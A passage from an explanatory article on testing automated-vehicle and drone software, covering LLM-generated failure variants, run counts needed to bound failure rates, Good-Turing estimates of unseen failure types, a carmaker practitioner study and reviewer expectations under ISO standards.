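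The researchers tested the method on 30 failures with six language models. For each failure, each model made one variant using the cause pattern and one using only a short summary and the failure type, which gave 180 variants per approach. Two doctoral students helped judge the variants.

| Verdict | With the cause pattern | Plain language-model generation |
|---|---|---|
| Cause clearly kept | 65 (36.1%) | 53 (29.4%) |
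| Borderline | 34 (18.9%) | 27 (15.0%) |
| Cause not kept | 81 (45.0%) | 100 (55.6%) |

On the strict measure, the cause pattern improved the result by 6.7 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.104. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten, so the improvement is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. When borderline cases count, the improvement is 10.6 points and is significant, with a p-value of 0.011.

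Even the second result needs some caution. The statistical test treated the 180 pairs as independent, but they came from only 30 failures, each used six times. A failure that was easy to preserve could improve the results for all six models. The published protocol also doesn't mention hiding the method from the reviewers, which would have been a useful precaution for borderline verdicts.

The results for collisions are less encouraging for testers who start from crash reports. When the original failure involved a collision, the method clearly kept the cause in 8 of 72 variants (11.1%), compared with 11 of 72 (15.3%) for plain generation. That difference could easily be chance. The method did much better on failures with a single label, such as a red-light violation alone, where it clearly kept the cause in 62.5% of variants. For failures with three labels, the share was 5.6%.

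Repeated attempts helped only at first. Nine of the 30 failures had no clearly successful variant after the first round, so the researchers gave one model the earlier results and asked for more variants. Two more rounds produced clearly successful variants for three of the nine. Another two rounds produced 72 variants but no clear success for any of the other six. The researchers suggest repairing the specific obstacle, such as a badly placed vehicle, instead of adding more history to the prompt.

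At a strict success rate of 36%, a tester who wants ten usable variants should expect to generate about 28. The study measured whether variants kept the cause in software that still had the fault. It didn't run them on a repaired version, so nobody yet knows how many incomplete repairs they would catch.

### How many clean runs are enough

The number of reruns needed to check a repair depends on how often the test failed before. The tester needs enough clean runs that the old software would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

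| Failure rate before the repair | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 65% (the SaFUZZ takeoff test, middle delays) | 3 |
| 20% (the Apollo crash that occurred in 4 of 20 runs) | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |

A tester can use these run counts to rule out a repair that did nothing, but not one that only made the failure less frequent. If a repair cut the failure rate from 20% to 5%, the software would still have a 49% chance of passing all 14 runs. Ruling out a remaining rate of 5% takes the 59 runs in the last row, whatever the rate was before the repair.

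The formula for random testing also gives the number of runs needed for a wider campaign. As calculated earlier, 700 random runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.43% with 95% confidence. At 80 seconds per run, the testing time grows quickly for lower limits.

| Highest failure rate the tester will accept | Clean runs needed | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 6.6 hours |
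| 0.43% | 700 | 16 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2.8 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 28 days |

The limit applies only to the mix of situations the tester sampled. Suppose one random city drive in 1,000 includes a stopped school bus. Then 700 drives have about a 50% chance of including none, and a perfect result would provide almost no evidence about how the vehicle handles school buses. The tester could instead put a stopped bus in all 700 runs and vary the rest at random. The 0.43% limit would then apply to simulated encounters with school buses.

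The runs also have to be independent, so 700 small variations of one incident don't qualify.

Testers should choose the number of runs in advance and decide what they will do if one fails. One failure in 700 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.68%. To allow for one failure and still keep the limit below 0.43%, testers would need about 1,110 runs.

Many teams would rather repair the fault and restart the count. That is sensible if the repair works, but each restart is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.5% per run and no repair changes it. Each attempt then has a 3% chance of reaching 700 clean runs, and the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is about 46%. A safety report should therefore include the abandoned attempts along with the final clean one.

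### Failures nobody has seen yet

A tester who keeps finding failures needs to know whether more testing is likely to reveal new types. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next failure will be of a type not seen before:

chance of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ failures observed

Suppose 4,000 random drone simulations produced 40 failures. The tally is invented.

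| Type of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Ignored mode request | 17 |
| Late geofence response | 9 |
| Landing in the wrong place | 6 |
| Unstable hover | 3 |
| Motors still running after landing | 2 |
| Circling a waypoint | 1 |
| Wrong return height | 1 |
| Mission restarted after landing | 1 |

Three types appeared only once among the 40 failures, so the estimated chance that the next failure is a new type is 3 ÷ 40 = 7.5%. If the tester removed one of the 40 failures at random, its type would be missing from the other 39 only if it was one of those three single cases, which happens 3 times in 40. The next failure is roughly as likely to be of a type missing from the first 40.

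Dividing by all 4,000 runs instead gives the chance that the next run will reveal a new type, 0.075%. At that rate, the next discovery should take about 1,333 runs, or 30 hours on one machine, which is worth doing if a machine is free for the weekend. The estimate doesn't show how many types remain or how serious they are, and a new type might be a flyaway. It also depends on how finely the team sorts its failures, since merging the last three types into "navigation error" would reduce it to zero.

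Applying the formula to incident reports is much riskier, because people don't file them at random. The same 40 failures could produce very different estimates:

| How people file the failures | Reports | Types seen once | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report for each failure | 40 | 3 | 7.5% |
| An extra report for each of the three unusual failures | 43 | 0 | 0% |
| One issue per type, with repeats merged | 8 | 8 | 100% |

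Removing duplicates carefully would correct the middle row, and counting repeats in the flight logs might correct the last row. Neither would help with a type of failure that people never report. The estimate is therefore best used only for random simulation runs, where the tester controls the sampling.

### Testing at one carmaker

Companies have not agreed on when to stop testing. For *From Research to Practice*, published in May 2026, Song and colleagues worked with 21 practitioners at one long-established carmaker. Four of them drew up 12 questions about testing automated driving, six of which concerned whether testing was complete. Five practitioners then rated all 12 for importance and urgency on a five-point scale.

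| Question | Average rating |
|---|---|
| How to argue that testing is complete for an end-to-end system | 4.40 |
| How to show that a simulation is credible | 4.20 |
| How to reuse safety evidence after software updates | 3.80 |
| How to argue that testing is complete for automated driving in general | 3.40 |
| Which measures define "enough testing" in traffic with several road users | 2.80 |

An end-to-end system relies on a single neural network. With five raters, a one-point change in one person's score moves the average by 0.2, so small differences in the table mean little. Despite the low rating for "enough testing", the company had not solved that problem, and its practitioners still found it hard to set coverage targets and to judge how much coverage they could achieve.

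The practitioners got little help with completeness from published research. From 1,389 papers, the team selected 17 that addressed the two top-rated questions. Sixteen were about generating critical scenarios, and only one was about completeness. The method in that paper selects real driving situations by skill, such as changing lanes, learns which combinations of speeds and distances are plausible, and then makes new versions. The practitioners found it relevant because they already did similar work with recorded drives, but they doubted that anyone could fully cover so many variables.

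Subset simulation, a technique already in use, estimates how often rare failures happen by working in stages. Suppose 10% of simulated drives bring the car within five metres of another vehicle. Among new drives similar to those, 10% come within two metres, and among new drives similar to that closer group, 10% end in a collision. Multiplying the three shares gives a collision rate of 0.1%. With 500 runs per stage, about 50 runs would reach each threshold, whereas 1,500 ordinary random runs would produce only one or two collisions. Like guided search, the method needs a score that rises steadily as a drive gets closer to failure.

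The practitioners also valued tests at the edge of what a car can physically handle, because these show differences between software versions most clearly. That makes them useful for checking repairs. But many of the company's scenarios were recorded drives that its tools couldn't fully search or modify, so it is hard to test a repair on variants of an incident. The review covers only one company, and other carmakers may have better tools or less ambitious goals.

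### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who has to judge a repair needs to be able to follow each incident to its tests and results. The recall form that Waymo filled in has sections for the defect, the safety risk and the remedy, but none for the tests that checked the remedy. A team can keep its own record, as in this invented example:

| Incident | Decision | Tests | Failures before repair | Failures after repair |
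|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode request ignored during takeoff | Selected | 40 variants, 20 runs each | 520 of 800 | 0 of 800 |
| Second report of the same event | Merged with the first | None | – | – |
| Drone clipped a thin branch | Rejected because the simulator can't model it | Moved to field tests | – | – |

The record should also give the software version, the assumed values and the person who approved each decision. It should include the rejected incidents, so that a reviewer can read a random sample and ask for more tests if the reasons for rejection are weak.

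Next, the reviewer can compare the tests with the conditions in which the company intends to operate. A table of the number of tests for each condition, such as night, rain, school zones and poor satellite reception, will show which conditions have none. ISO 34502, an international standard for evaluating automated driving with scenarios, supports this kind of systematic search by deriving critical scenarios from problems with perception, surrounding traffic and vehicle control. This guidance applies to limited-access highways, so it wouldn't cover a school bus on a street in Austin.

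ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for instance because a sensor misreads a scene or the designers overlooked a situation. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to evaluate the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. Incident replays and variants mostly help with evaluating known scenarios. For the search, a reviewer should expect random tests with a stated distribution, an analysis of hazards that nobody has reported, and monitoring after release. Developers set and justify their own acceptance criteria, so the standard doesn't give a universal number of runs.

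Legal requirements for test scenarios vary. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles set a minimum list of traffic situations, such as lane changes and turns, and call for manufacturers to add others that suit their operating conditions. In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes but not to turn them into tests. Part 107 requires the remote pilot of a small drone to check the aircraft and the surroundings before a flight but doesn't require simulated scenarios. A drone team that wants an outside review of its incident tests will therefore usually have to arrange one itself.
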